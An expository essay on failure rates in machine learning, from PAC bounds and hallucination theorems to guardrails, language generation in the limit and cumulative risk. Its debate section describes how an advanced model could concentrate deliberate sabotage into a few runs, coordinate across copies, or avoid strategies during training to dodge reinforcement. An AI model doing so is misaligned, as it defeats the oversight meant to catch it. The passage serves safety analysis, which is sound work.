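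2. It labels all m requests correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. This is no more than δ if m satisfies the bound.

Take |H| = 2²⁰, about a million rules, and δ = 0.05. Then ln|H| + ln(1/δ) is about 16.86.

| Error tolerance ε | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16,900 |
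| One in a million | 16.9 million |
| One in a billion | 16.9 billion |
| 0 | no finite number |

Dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of examples required by ten. Lowering δ has a much smaller effect, since going from 0.05 to one in a million takes only 64% more examples. The number of examples also grows with the logarithm of the size of H, but H is enormous for neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power 16 billion settings, so the bound requires about 11 trillion examples at ε = 0.001.

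The last row of the table needs a separate argument because the bound gives a sufficient number of examples, and fewer might be enough. Suppose two of the rules disagree on only one input, which has a probability of one in 100 million. A sample of 16.9 million examples misses that input about 84% of the time, leaving the developer with no evidence about which rule is perfect. Any method of choosing between them will therefore be wrong at least 42% of the time for at least one of the two possible answers, far more than δ allows. With more examples, the same problem arises for a rarer input, so no finite m guarantees a failure rate of zero for every distribution.

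The quantifiers are in the same order as in the definition of a limit. The number of examples m may depend on ε, as N does in that definition, but the same m has to work for every distribution of inputs.

### When every input is common enough

The argument above relies on inputs that can be arbitrarily rare. If every possible input has probability at least μ, then a rule with fixed responses and an error rate below μ must have an error rate of zero, by the earlier argument about finitely many inputs. The proof of the PAC bound works with μ in place of ε, so (1/μ)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough to find a perfect rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

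With 1,000 equally likely inputs and the same H and δ as before, that is about 16,900 examples. Memorising would take fewer, since a sample of about 9,900 contains every one of the 1,000 inputs with probability at least 95%. For the language model with 10⁴⁷⁰ equally likely inputs, either method would need more than 10⁴⁷⁰ examples. And the zero is still only probable, because a developer who gets an unlucky sample may pick an imperfect rule without noticing. (Some learners do stop making mistakes altogether, at a time nobody can name in advance, which is the subject of the next section.)

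### Failures on infinitely many inputs

Researchers disagree about whether language models must always hallucinate, that is, produce plausible falsehoods. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a program that gives one output for each input string, and the truth as a function f that gives the only correct output. In their sense, a model hallucinates if it differs from f on even one string. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a way of constructing something that disagrees with every item on a list:

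1. List the models, in every state of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and list all possible strings as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Choose f(s₀) to differ from h₀(s₀).
3. Choose f(s₁) to differ from both h₀(s₁) and h₁(s₁). In general, choose f(sᵢ) to differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ.
4. The model hₖ is then wrong on sₖ and on every later string, which makes infinitely many failures.

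The list can include every model whose running time is polynomial in the length of the input, and Xu and colleagues point out that this covers all existing language models. They also prove that any single computable model, however slow, fails in the same way on some computable f.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model hallucinates. But they also prove that, for any truth and any distribution of inputs, enough correct training examples can bring the probability of hallucination below any ε above zero, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The learner in their proof memorises its examples and returns an empty string for everything else. This works because, for any distribution, inputs beyond some length have a total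 probability below ε/2, and only finitely many strings are shorter than that. With enough examples, the short strings that the learner hasn't seen also have a very small total probability.

Both results hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose the string sᵢ has probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. The strings from sₖ onwards then have a total probability of 1/2ᵏ, so the failures that the diagonal argument proves for h₃₀ occur about once in a billion uses. If every string has a positive probability, and the truth is one that every computable model gets wrong somewhere, then every computable model has a failure rate above zero. But for any positive number, some computable model has a failure rate below it, so the set of failure rates has an infimum of zero and no minimum.

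The disagreement is about what matters in practice. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control. Their theorem does not cover models that get information about f from a source other than training examples, such as a database. Suzuki and colleagues reply that engineers routinely ignore events whose probability they can make arbitrarily small. Their example is Shannon's source coding theorem, the basis of data compression, which allows a code to fail on a large set of messages if the set is improbable enough. They argue that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault.

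Suzuki and colleagues are right that diagonalisation implies no particular failure rate, but their own theorem is no more practical. With an alphabet of 27 characters and a cut-off at 20 characters, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, and they acknowledge that the number can be huge. They also show that no learner can succeed on every distribution with a number of examples fixed in advance. A developer who knows how quickly long inputs become rare can work out a sufficient number, but otherwise the number needed depends on the unknown distribution.

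Both theorems also allow inputs of any length. If a system has a maximum input length, it has finitely many possible inputs, and some table of answers is right on all of them. Xu and colleagues warn more concretely that some tasks take too much computation for such systems. Listing all strings of n characters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so any model that runs in polynomial time fails once n is large enough, however it was trained.

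### A floor from facts that appear once

A different argument gives a hallucination rate well above zero. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, which no rule can predict from other facts. They proved that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, hallucinates on such facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

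Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating how often the next observation will be something new. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) explains that the estimate is the fraction of observations in the sample that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear once, roughly 20% of the birthdays in fresh text from the same source will be missing from the training set. A calibrated model has to produce statements about unfamiliar people at roughly that rate, but it cannot tell which of 365 dates is right, so nearly all of these statements are false.

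Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and c measures miscalibration. For birthdays, W is 364. With s = 0.2, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 0.19. Early training tends to make c small, because a model with a large c could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

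The bound keeps the error rate from approaching zero only if s stays above some positive number as the data grow. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of items appears once, however large the collection becomes. But they see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to publications, which usually appear many times, or to get arithmetic wrong. A model's design can also set a floor. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only the previous two words and has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model's input is the same in both cases, so it fails at least half the time, even with unlimited data.

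A model can get below the minimum error rate by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a database of fixed questions and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, the models produced by the first stage of training. A model that never errs must be badly calibrated by their measure, and later training can make it so.

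A system that always declines to answer is useless. According to *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), the substantive question is how many inputs a system can answer without hallucinating. *Innovation* (2026) proves, in a model where true statements are sparse, that a system which gives any probability to statements beyond its data will almost certainly hallucinate at a rate proportional to that probability. A system can therefore reach a failure rate of zero by always declining, but only if declining doesn't count as a failure.

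Limited memory makes it harder for a system to decline to answer. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyse a system that has to recognise a set of random facts using limited storage. Even with perfect data, a system that makes the best use of its storage will be confident about some falsehoods too. When facts are rare among plausible claims, accepting every fact and only one falsehood in a million takes roughly 20 bits per fact. Zero errors are possible, but an exact record of a million facts among 10¹⁵ plausible claims needs about 31 bits per fact, roughly half as much storage again.

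Most current tests also discourage models from declining to answer, because they score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer while awarding one for each correct answer. This would reduce guessing, but a well-calibrated model that follows the instruction may still get up to 10% of its answers wrong.

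### Errors in a learned reward

The last section's running example used a reward that always identified failures correctly. In practice, developers often train a reward model on human judgements and then train the system to score well on it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) studied how errors in the learned reward affect regret, which is how far the finished system's true reward falls short of the best possible. They proved that a low enough average error on the training data guarantees low regret. Yet for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions still permit high regret.

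Suppose a system has to choose between a good response with a true reward of 1 and a dangerous one with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the good response correctly but gives the dangerous one a 2. If the dangerous response makes up one in a million of the training examples, the reward model's average error is two millionths. But a system that maximises the learned reward will choose the dangerous response every time.

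Now suppose the share of dangerous responses in the data is fixed at p, which is at most one half. The dangerous response can score at least as high as the good one only if the errors in the two scores total at least 1. The average error is then at least p. So an average error below p guarantees the right choice, just as an error below μ guaranteed a perfect rule.

The two results differ in whether the error threshold can depend on the distribution. Every distribution that covers all the responses has an error low enough to guarantee low regret, but no single error above zero is low enough for every distribution. A developer who aims for an error of 0.001 without checking how often the data contain dangerous responses therefore has no guarantee of low regret.

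Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe a similar problem in self-driving cars. A car that imitates human drivers slightly better on wide, empty roads can have a lower average loss than another car while handling rare hazards far worse. They propose to replace the single average with many requirements, each with its own data and acceptable loss, so that doing well on empty roads can't make up for hitting obstacles. They also propose to test the system on requirements not used in training.

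This helps with hazards that someone has thought to include, but the guarantee for new requirements still allows some error. Their measure of misalignment is the average, across requirements, of the squared amount by which the system's loss exceeds the acceptable level. Their simplest method needs about 350,000 freshly drawn requirements and 70 million examples to estimate the gap between new and old requirements to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. An average of 0.01 could still mean that the system fails one requirement in a hundred as badly as possible.

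### Safety in the limit

Some alignment researchers hope for proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as data, training time and network capacity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, calls these proofs asymptotic guarantees.

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen argues that it may be hard to prove any safety guarantee stronger than an asymptotic one. Cohen imagines an agent that correctly learns what people value from its observations. Some finite sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a positive probability of flipping exactly the bits needed to create that sequence, so the probability that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime is below 1. Over time, though, the proportion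 of flipped bits should settle at a rate low enough for a competent learner to handle, so Cohen expects the agent to be safe asymptotically.

Cohen calls this a risk worth taking, and the probability can be extremely small. If a disaster requires 1,000 particular bits to flip, each independently with a probability of one in 10¹⁵, its probability is one in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. The argument rules out little more than a lifetime failure probability of exactly zero on physical hardware.

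One commenter objected to the title, arguing that asymptotic safety is not the only alternative to safety with probability 1. A PAC-type bound, for example, might show that the agent is nearly optimal by a given time with high probability. Another pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent hands the decision to an advisor whenever it is not confident that an action is safe. This method has a regret bound that also covers the agent's early behaviour, assuming the advisor avoids irreversible mistakes. A third noticed that "not safe with probability 1" could mean that the agent will certainly be unsafe or, as Cohen intended, that it might be.

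Such replies matter because asymptotic safety alone is a weak guarantee. An agent that causes a catastrophe on its first day and behaves perfectly afterwards still satisfies it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose checking each action before the agent takes it. They compare the method to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If even the most pessimistic member thinks an action's risk is acceptable, so does the member who is right. In the mathematical version, each theory starts with a prior probability, which the system updates as data arrive. A guardrail blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a risk of harm.

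If observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, and the true theory has a positive prior probability, then almost surely, after some number N of observations, the guardrail's estimate never understates the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't give a value for N. For observations that are dependent or come from a changing distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of harm that holds at every time step simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guardrail must take into account every theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones, where α is less than δ times the true theory's prior. With 1,024 theories that have equal priors and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005.

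In a test of the guardrails, a simulated agent chose among ten actions, some of which could cause an explosion. With α close to zero there were few explosions, but the guardrail blocked almost every action and the agent earned little reward. As with hallucination, a system can avoid most failures by doing very little. The guarantee also doesn't rule out harm, because the guardrail allows any action whose estimated risk is below its threshold.

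Bengio points out in the blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power can bring a neural network's estimates closer to the true Bayesian probabilities without more data, which could improve safety. However, the limit is the correct posterior given the available data, and that posterior may still favour a false theory. With any finite amount of computing power, the estimates also contain some error, which Bengio lists as an open problem.

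*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises the more serious objection that the bound implies nothing if the system does not consider the true theory. Checking that it does would mean checking that the system understands the world well enough to foresee harm, which is much of the original safety problem. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the probabilities would concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

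### Debate and the placing of failures

A proposal from the UK AI Security Institute accepts some errors from the start. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe enough to do research inside an AI company. Two AI systems debate whether an answer or action is right, and a human, or a model that simulates one, judges the debate. The aim is a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both sides. The developer would have to show that

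1. training has brought the system close to the best strategy,
2. a system playing such a strategy makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases,
3. continued training during use keeps this fraction below a slightly larger ε, and
4. a system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining and T the total number of decisions. The proposed bound on the total loss is then, up to a constant factor,

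ρk√T + ρε′T.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of ρk/√T + ρε′. The part due to the delay in retraining tends to zero as T grows, but the part due to mistakes stays at ρε′, so continued training cannot lower the bound below that value. With k = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, and ignoring the constant factor, the two parts are equal only after 10 billion decisions.

Buhl and colleagues treat each mistake as the worst action available and ask how many of them serious sabotage would take. To make sabotage harder, the developers run the system in a data centre with no outside connection, reset the data centre after each run, and require the system's research papers to pass repeated debates before anyone uses them.

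The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda explains why a small ε is not enough. Learning theory normally treats failures as random draws from the data distribution, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose where they fall. Suppose each run consists of 10,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and sabotage takes 100 bad actions in the same run. If failures are independent, a run has 10 on average, and the chance of 100 or more is below one in 10⁶⁰. But over 1,000 runs, the same error rate allows 10,000 bad actions. A model that could coordinate its behaviour across runs could concentrate them in 100 runs and sabotage each one, without raising its average error rate above 0.001.

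Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent such coordination, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. Repeated checks have a similar weakness when their errors aren't independent. If five debates each independently miss a false paper 10% of the time, all five miss it once in 100,000 times. But adding more debates doesn't help catch a flaw that every debate misses for the same reason.

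The argument fails in a high-stakes setting, where a single action could be catastrophic, because retraining after the mistake comes too late and an error rate of ε no longer rules out disaster. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. They suggest generating many candidate actions and checking them before the system acts, but expect this to solve only part of the problem. Even for low stakes, they don't think a developer could make a strong case with current techniques. A major gap is that developers can't reliably show that a model didn't avoid good strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

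Human judges also make errors, and a reply in the comments on the agenda suggests treating these with the same caution, by assuming that the judges are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions rather than that their errors average out. The debate would then test whether those errors could change the answer if they fell in the worst possible places, and report uncertainty if so.

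## Learners that stop making mistakes at an unknown time

The second developer in the opening table had a failure rate of zero from the 50th system on. Some learners provably behave this way, making finitely many mistakes and then never making another. Often, though, nobody can tell whether the last mistake has happened. Researchers have studied such learners since 1967, when E. Mark Gold defined identification in the limit.

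### Identification in the limit

Gold's model describes learning a language from correct examples alone. A language here is any set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, present the model as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language K from a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, then shows the learner strings from K one at a time. The opponent chooses the order, but every string of K must eventually appear. After each string the learner guesses which candidate is K, and it is never told whether the guess was right. The learner identifies K in the limit if there is a step t\* from which every guess is right. The step t\* may depend on K and on the order of the examples.

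For example, let the strings be integers and let the candidate Lₙ contain every integer from −n upwards, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner always guesses the smallest candidate that contains all the numbers shown so far. Suppose K is L₅.

| Step | Number shown | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | L₀ |
| 2 | −2 | L₂ |
| 3 | 0 | L₂ |
| 4 | −4 | L₄ |
| 5 | 12 | L₄ |
| 6 | −5 | L₅ |
| 7 onwards | any numbers from −5 up | L₅ |

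The learner changes its guess for the last time at step 6, but it cannot determine that this change is the last. It also changed its guess at steps 2 and 4, when a new lowest number arrived, and the next number could be −6. If K were L₉, the first million steps could be the same. The learner has stopped making mistakes, but no finite number of examples can confirm this.

Even with only two candidate languages, there may be no limit on how late the learner makes its last mistake. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, one language contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length. The learner guesses the even-length language until an odd-length string appears, and an opponent who has chosen the language of all strings can delay that string for as long as it likes.

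Identification becomes impossible if we add one more candidate to the number example, the set of all whole numbers. The opponent then proceeds as follows:

1. It shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses L₀. The learner has to do so eventually, or it would fail if K were L₀.
2. It shows −1 and continues upwards from where it stopped, until the learner guesses L₁.
3. It does the same with −2, −3 and so on.

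Every whole number eventually appears, so K is the set of all whole numbers, but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make this argument with a larger collection, the arithmetic progressions.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections a learner can identify. Each candidate L must have a finite "telltale" set of its strings, such that no other candidate containing the telltale lies entirely inside L. In the number example, −5 alone is a telltale for L₅. The set of all whole numbers has no telltale, because any finite set of numbers also fits into some Lₙ. Finite collections always meet this condition, but few interesting infinite ones do.

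### Generation in the limit

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version of the task, the learner outputs a string at each step instead of naming K. From some step on, every output must be a string of K that the opponent has not yet shown. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, where "countable" means that the languages can be put in a list, even an endless one.

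In the number example, the learner can output one more than the largest number shown. Any candidate that contains a number also contains all higher ones, so this learner never makes a mistake, even in the version where identification is impossible.

In the general method, a candidate is consistent if it contains every string shown so far. A consistent candidate is critical if it lies inside every consistent candidate before it in the list.

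1. K has some position z in the list. Any earlier candidate that lacks a string of K drops out when that string appears. After finitely many steps, every consistent candidate before K contains K, so K is critical from then on.
2. If two candidates are critical, the later one lies inside the earlier one.
3. At step t, the learner looks at the first t candidates and outputs an unseen string from the last critical one. Once t has reached z and K is critical, that candidate is K or a part of K, so the output is right.

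The learner never finds out which candidate is K. Generating is easier than identifying because the outputs must belong to K but, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out, need not include all of its strings. A candidate that is too small therefore causes no errors, but the learner may end up using an ever smaller part of K.

If the collection is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method makes no mistakes after it has seen a certain number of distinct examples. That number depends only on the collection, so we can predict when the mistakes will end. For infinite collections, the number generally also depends on K, which the learner does not know.

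### How many mistakes, and how late

A learner may make very few mistakes and still make its last one very late. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an example with two languages that have exactly n strings in common. The opponent shows the common strings first, and the learner outputs common strings that the opponent has not yet shown. At step n + 1 none are left, so the learner must output a string from only one of the languages, and the opponent chooses the other language as K. If n is a million, the learner makes its only mistake after a million correct outputs.

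For N candidates, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a learner can keep the total number of mistakes to log₂ N, rounded down, which is 19 for a million candidates. Their method uses weights:

1. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, so the total weight is N.
2. The learner outputs the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the largest combined weight.
3. When the next example arrives, the learner drops the candidates that lack it. It doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that lacks the learner's own output.
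4. The total weight never grows. The learner could have output the example itself, so the candidates containing the example weighed no more than those containing the output. The weight that the doubling adds is therefore no more than the weight that the learner drops.
5. Each mistake doubles the weight of K, which starts at 1 and can never exceed N. So there are at most log₂ N mistakes.

No bound that depends only on N can be lower. The same method makes its last mistake as early as any learner can guarantee.

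When the list of languages is infinite, a learner may be unable to both make few mistakes and stop making them early. A similar method makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes if K is the ith language, which is at most 60 for the millionth. But Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list on which any learner that meets an earlier guarantee on the time of the last mistake can make mistakes in proportion to i, or about a million for the millionth language. The learner that makes at most 60 mistakes also eventually stops making them, but possibly much later.

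A bound on the number of mistakes is rarely enough to tell when they have ended. The learner gets no feedback, so it cannot count its mistakes. An outside observer who had counted 19 mistakes by the learner with a million candidates would know that no more could follow, but after 18 the observer could not tell whether there would be another.

### Safe generation

A string can belong to the right language, K, and still be harmful. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) therefore adds a harmful language, H, which the opponent picks from a second list. The opponent shows strings from both languages and labels each one K or H. A string that belongs to both may appear with the label K long before it appears with the label H.

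The safe strings are those in K but not in H. If there are infinitely many, the learner must output only unseen safe strings from some step on. If there are finitely many or none, it must eventually output only a special stop symbol.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no learner can do this for every pair of lists, because such a learner would make it possible to identify any language. We could test whether candidate A lies inside candidate B by treating A as the true language and B as the harmful one, then checking whether the learner finds a string of A outside B. With enough such tests, we could put smaller candidates before larger ones and pick the first consistent candidate, which would rule out the overly large candidates that make identification impossible. The proof also works if the learner may output anything when no safe string exists, so the stop symbol is not the main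 difficulty.

They then look for assumptions that would help.

| Assumption | Is safe generation always possible? |
|---|---|
| Learners can identify both K and H | No |
| The learner can ask whether one language lies inside another | No |
| Both of the above | Yes |
| Every pair of candidates leaves infinitely many safe strings | Yes |
| Only finitely many strings of K are harmful | Yes |

For identifiable languages, their proof relies on the fact that no program can always decide in finite time whether any safe string exists. That is not quite enough, because a learner in the limit could answer "none" until it found one. The conclusion still holds, because the learner must also distinguish finitely many safe strings from infinitely many, and no program can always do that even in the limit. For any program, one can construct a harmful language that leaves another string safe each time the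 program answers "finitely many" and leaves no more strings safe while it answers "infinitely many".

If every pair of candidates leaves infinitely many safe strings, the learner can be cautious about both languages by picking a small candidate for K, as in ordinary generation, and a large one for H. It will still have strings left to output. If only finitely many strings of K are harmful, ordinary generation is enough, because the opponent eventually shows all the harmful strings of K and the learner never outputs a string it has already seen.

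Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that very broad definitions of harm can make the task intractable, whereas avoiding all strings that contain the word "bomb" should be easy. Their impossibility results concern the worst pairs of lists and do not show that any particular safety requirement is impossible to meet. They also prove that identifying the set of safe strings is impossible in general, using an example in which the positive odd numbers belong to every candidate for K and to no candidate for H. In that example, a learner could still generate safely from the first step by outputting unseen odd numbers.

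### Detecting hallucinations

A separate detector might be able to judge whether a model still makes mistakes. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) defines K as the set of true statements and G as the set of statements a model can produce. The detector sees examples from K and can check whether any given string is in G. It must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether G contains anything outside K.

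Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible for exactly those collections that a learner can identify. The number example shows why. Suppose the model can output any whole number. If the opponent shows only numbers from −5 up, the detector must eventually answer "hallucinates", because K may be L₅. The opponent then shows −6, waits for the same answer, then shows −7, and so on. K is the set of all whole numbers, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector wrongly answers "hallucinates" infinitely often.

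Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also sees false examples, with the opponent going through all possible strings and marking each one as true or false. The detector answers "does not hallucinate" until it finds that a string marked false is in G, and "hallucinates" from then on.

With labelled bad examples, the detector is right in the limit, but it can never confirm that a model has no hallucinations. Once it concludes that a model hallucinates, it never changes its verdict. A verdict of "does not hallucinate" may be right from the beginning, but the detector can't rule out that the next string will overturn it.

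Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training models on human feedback. The support is weak because the theorem assumes correct labels for every possible string, and people can label only a tiny fraction. They list as open questions how many labels a detector needs and whether it can cope with wrong ones.

A yes-or-no verdict also suits language models poorly. A model that samples from a full softmax can produce any text, so it hallucinates in this sense if even one string is false. Karbasi and colleagues suggest that later work could more usefully try to detect whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold.

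### Infinitely many mistakes at a vanishing frequency

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows the learner to make mistakes forever, provided that their share of all outputs tends to zero. For example, a learner that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never stops making mistakes, but it makes only 19 in its first million steps, or about 0.002%, and the share keeps falling.

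They also give an example of a learner whose share of correct outputs approaches 1 without reaching it. At step n the learner outputs a batch of n strings, exactly one of which is wrong, so the correct share is (n − 1)/n. This requires batches that grow without limit. If batch size has a maximum, the correct share can tend to 1 only by equalling 1 from some step on, for the same reason as with the finitely many inputs in the opening section.

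The extra mistakes let the learner cover more of the language. Coverage is the share of K that the learner eventually outputs. Suppose the opponent never shows some strings of K, and the learner may not repeat strings. If the opponent reveals a steady share a of K, the best general coverage guarantee with finitely many mistakes is a/2. Strauss and colleagues guarantee the larger of 1 − a and a/3.

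| Share revealed | Guaranteed coverage, finitely many mistakes | Guaranteed coverage, vanishing frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 27% |

The new method has the better guarantee only when the opponent reveals less than two thirds of the language. If the opponent reveals all of it, letting the learner make mistakes at a rate that tends to zero does not improve the guarantee of one half. But if even 1% of the learner's outputs may repeat strings it has already seen, it can achieve full coverage while its share of mistakes still tends to zero.

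The learner gains coverage by experimenting. On most steps it uses a method that eventually stops making mistakes, but on rare steps it outputs the next string from a list of all possible strings. If it experiments only on steps that are powers of two, its hundredth experiment comes at step 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If it experiments on square-numbered steps, the hundredth comes at about step 10,000, but up to 999 of the first million outputs may be wrong. The frequency of mistakes tends to zero under both schedules.

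This is a poor bargain if a single mistake can be catastrophic, because the total number of mistakes may grow without limit. (The next section deals with when shrinking failure probabilities add up to a finite total.)

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, ask whether allowing infinitely many mistakes makes more collections learnable. They prove that:

- on some collections, a learner can bring the frequency of mistakes to zero in the limit but cannot keep their number finite,
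- for every rate β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection on which some learner keeps the long-run frequency of mistakes to β, but none can guarantee a lower one, and
- on some collections, an opponent can prevent any given learner from ever producing a single correct string.

The second result shows that the lowest possible failure rate can take any value, and that some learner attains it in each case. Allowing more mistakes does not always increase coverage. For one collection of languages, a learner can succeed with finitely many mistakes, but its outputs make up a vanishing share of the language, and no learner can guarantee a larger share, however often it errs.

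All these separations between rates require uncountable collections, which are too large to list. The languages that computer programs can recognise can be listed, because there are only finitely many programs of each length. These floors therefore don't apply to them, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem does.

### Training sets, computing limits and safety

The models in this section assume an endless stream of examples. A developer trains on a finite set, and no theorem here guarantees that the learner makes its last mistake before training ends. Some of the impossibility proofs also assume an opponent who holds back the most informative examples. Real data do not come from such an opponent, which makes these proofs look too pessimistic, although Karbasi and colleagues argue that their results also hold for randomly drawn examples.

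Most of the theorems also assume that all the examples are correct. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, let the opponent insert finitely many wrong ones. Generation is still possible for every countable collection of languages, but for some pairs of languages, no single number of examples is enough for every possible number of wrong ones.

The true language may not be on the list of candidates. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) constructs a collection for this case in which the candidates' error probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero but none equals zero. A learner choosing from this collection could not find a perfect candidate even with unlimited data.

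*Language Generation* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) shows that even simple classes of languages may require more examples than any computable bound. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) shows that limited memory hinders generation less than identification. A learner that remembers nothing can still generate from every countable collection if it outputs an infinite set of strings at each step and no example repeats infinitely often, whereas a learner that remembers only its last guess may be unable to identify the right language among just three.

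Membership in a language is a crude substitute for safety. In these models a string is either acceptable or not, regardless of who receives it or what came before it. But the same dosage instructions may help a nurse and endanger a child, and whether "yes" is a safe answer can depend on the question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, where the learner must complete a given text, but the completed text is still either in the language or outside it.

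## Small failure rates over long use

A learner's mistakes can become ever rarer without stopping, as when it errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The difference between a very low failure rate and a rate of zero also matters when people use one system many times. The two are hard to tell apart on a single use, but if the rate isn't zero, the chance of at least one failure grows as the uses add up.

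### A constant rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of the other uses. It gets through one use safely with probability 1 − p, and through n uses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The expected number of failures is np, whether or not the uses are independent. The running example has a rate of about 4.6 in ten million.

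| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00046 | 0.046% |
| 100,000 | 0.046 | 4.5% |
| 1 million | 0.46 | 37% |
| 10 million | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1 billion | 460 | almost 100% |

A failure becomes more likely than not after about 1.5 million uses. The chance of a billion uses without a failure is below one in 10¹⁹⁹.

The chance of at least one failure in n uses is at most np, where p is the failure rate, so it tends to zero if p tends to zero while n stays fixed. But for any fixed p above zero, the chance tends to 1 as n grows. It stays at zero for every n only if p is exactly zero. The difference between a tiny rate and zero starts to matter when n is comparable to 1/p. At a rate of one in 10¹⁵, the probability of a failure is at most one in a million over a billion uses, but about 63% over 10¹⁵ uses.

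### Two falling rates

Now suppose the developer keeps improving the system, so that the chance of a failure in period n is 1/n, starting from n = 2. A period can be a day, a year or a single use. If the periods are independent, the chance of no failure up to period N is

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × ((N − 1)/N) = 1/N,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. This tends to zero, so the system will eventually fail with probability 1, although its failure rate tends to zero as well.

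If the chance of a failure is 1/n² instead, each factor is 1 − 1/n² = (n − 1)(n + 1)/n², and the product splits into two:

1. The factors (n − 1)/n multiply to 1/N, as before.
2. The factors (n + 1)/n are 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, and multiply to (N + 1)/2.

The second system's chance of no failure up to period N is therefore (N + 1)/(2N), which approaches one half as N grows. After a million periods, the first system has a one in a million chance of never having failed, and the second has a 50.00005% chance.

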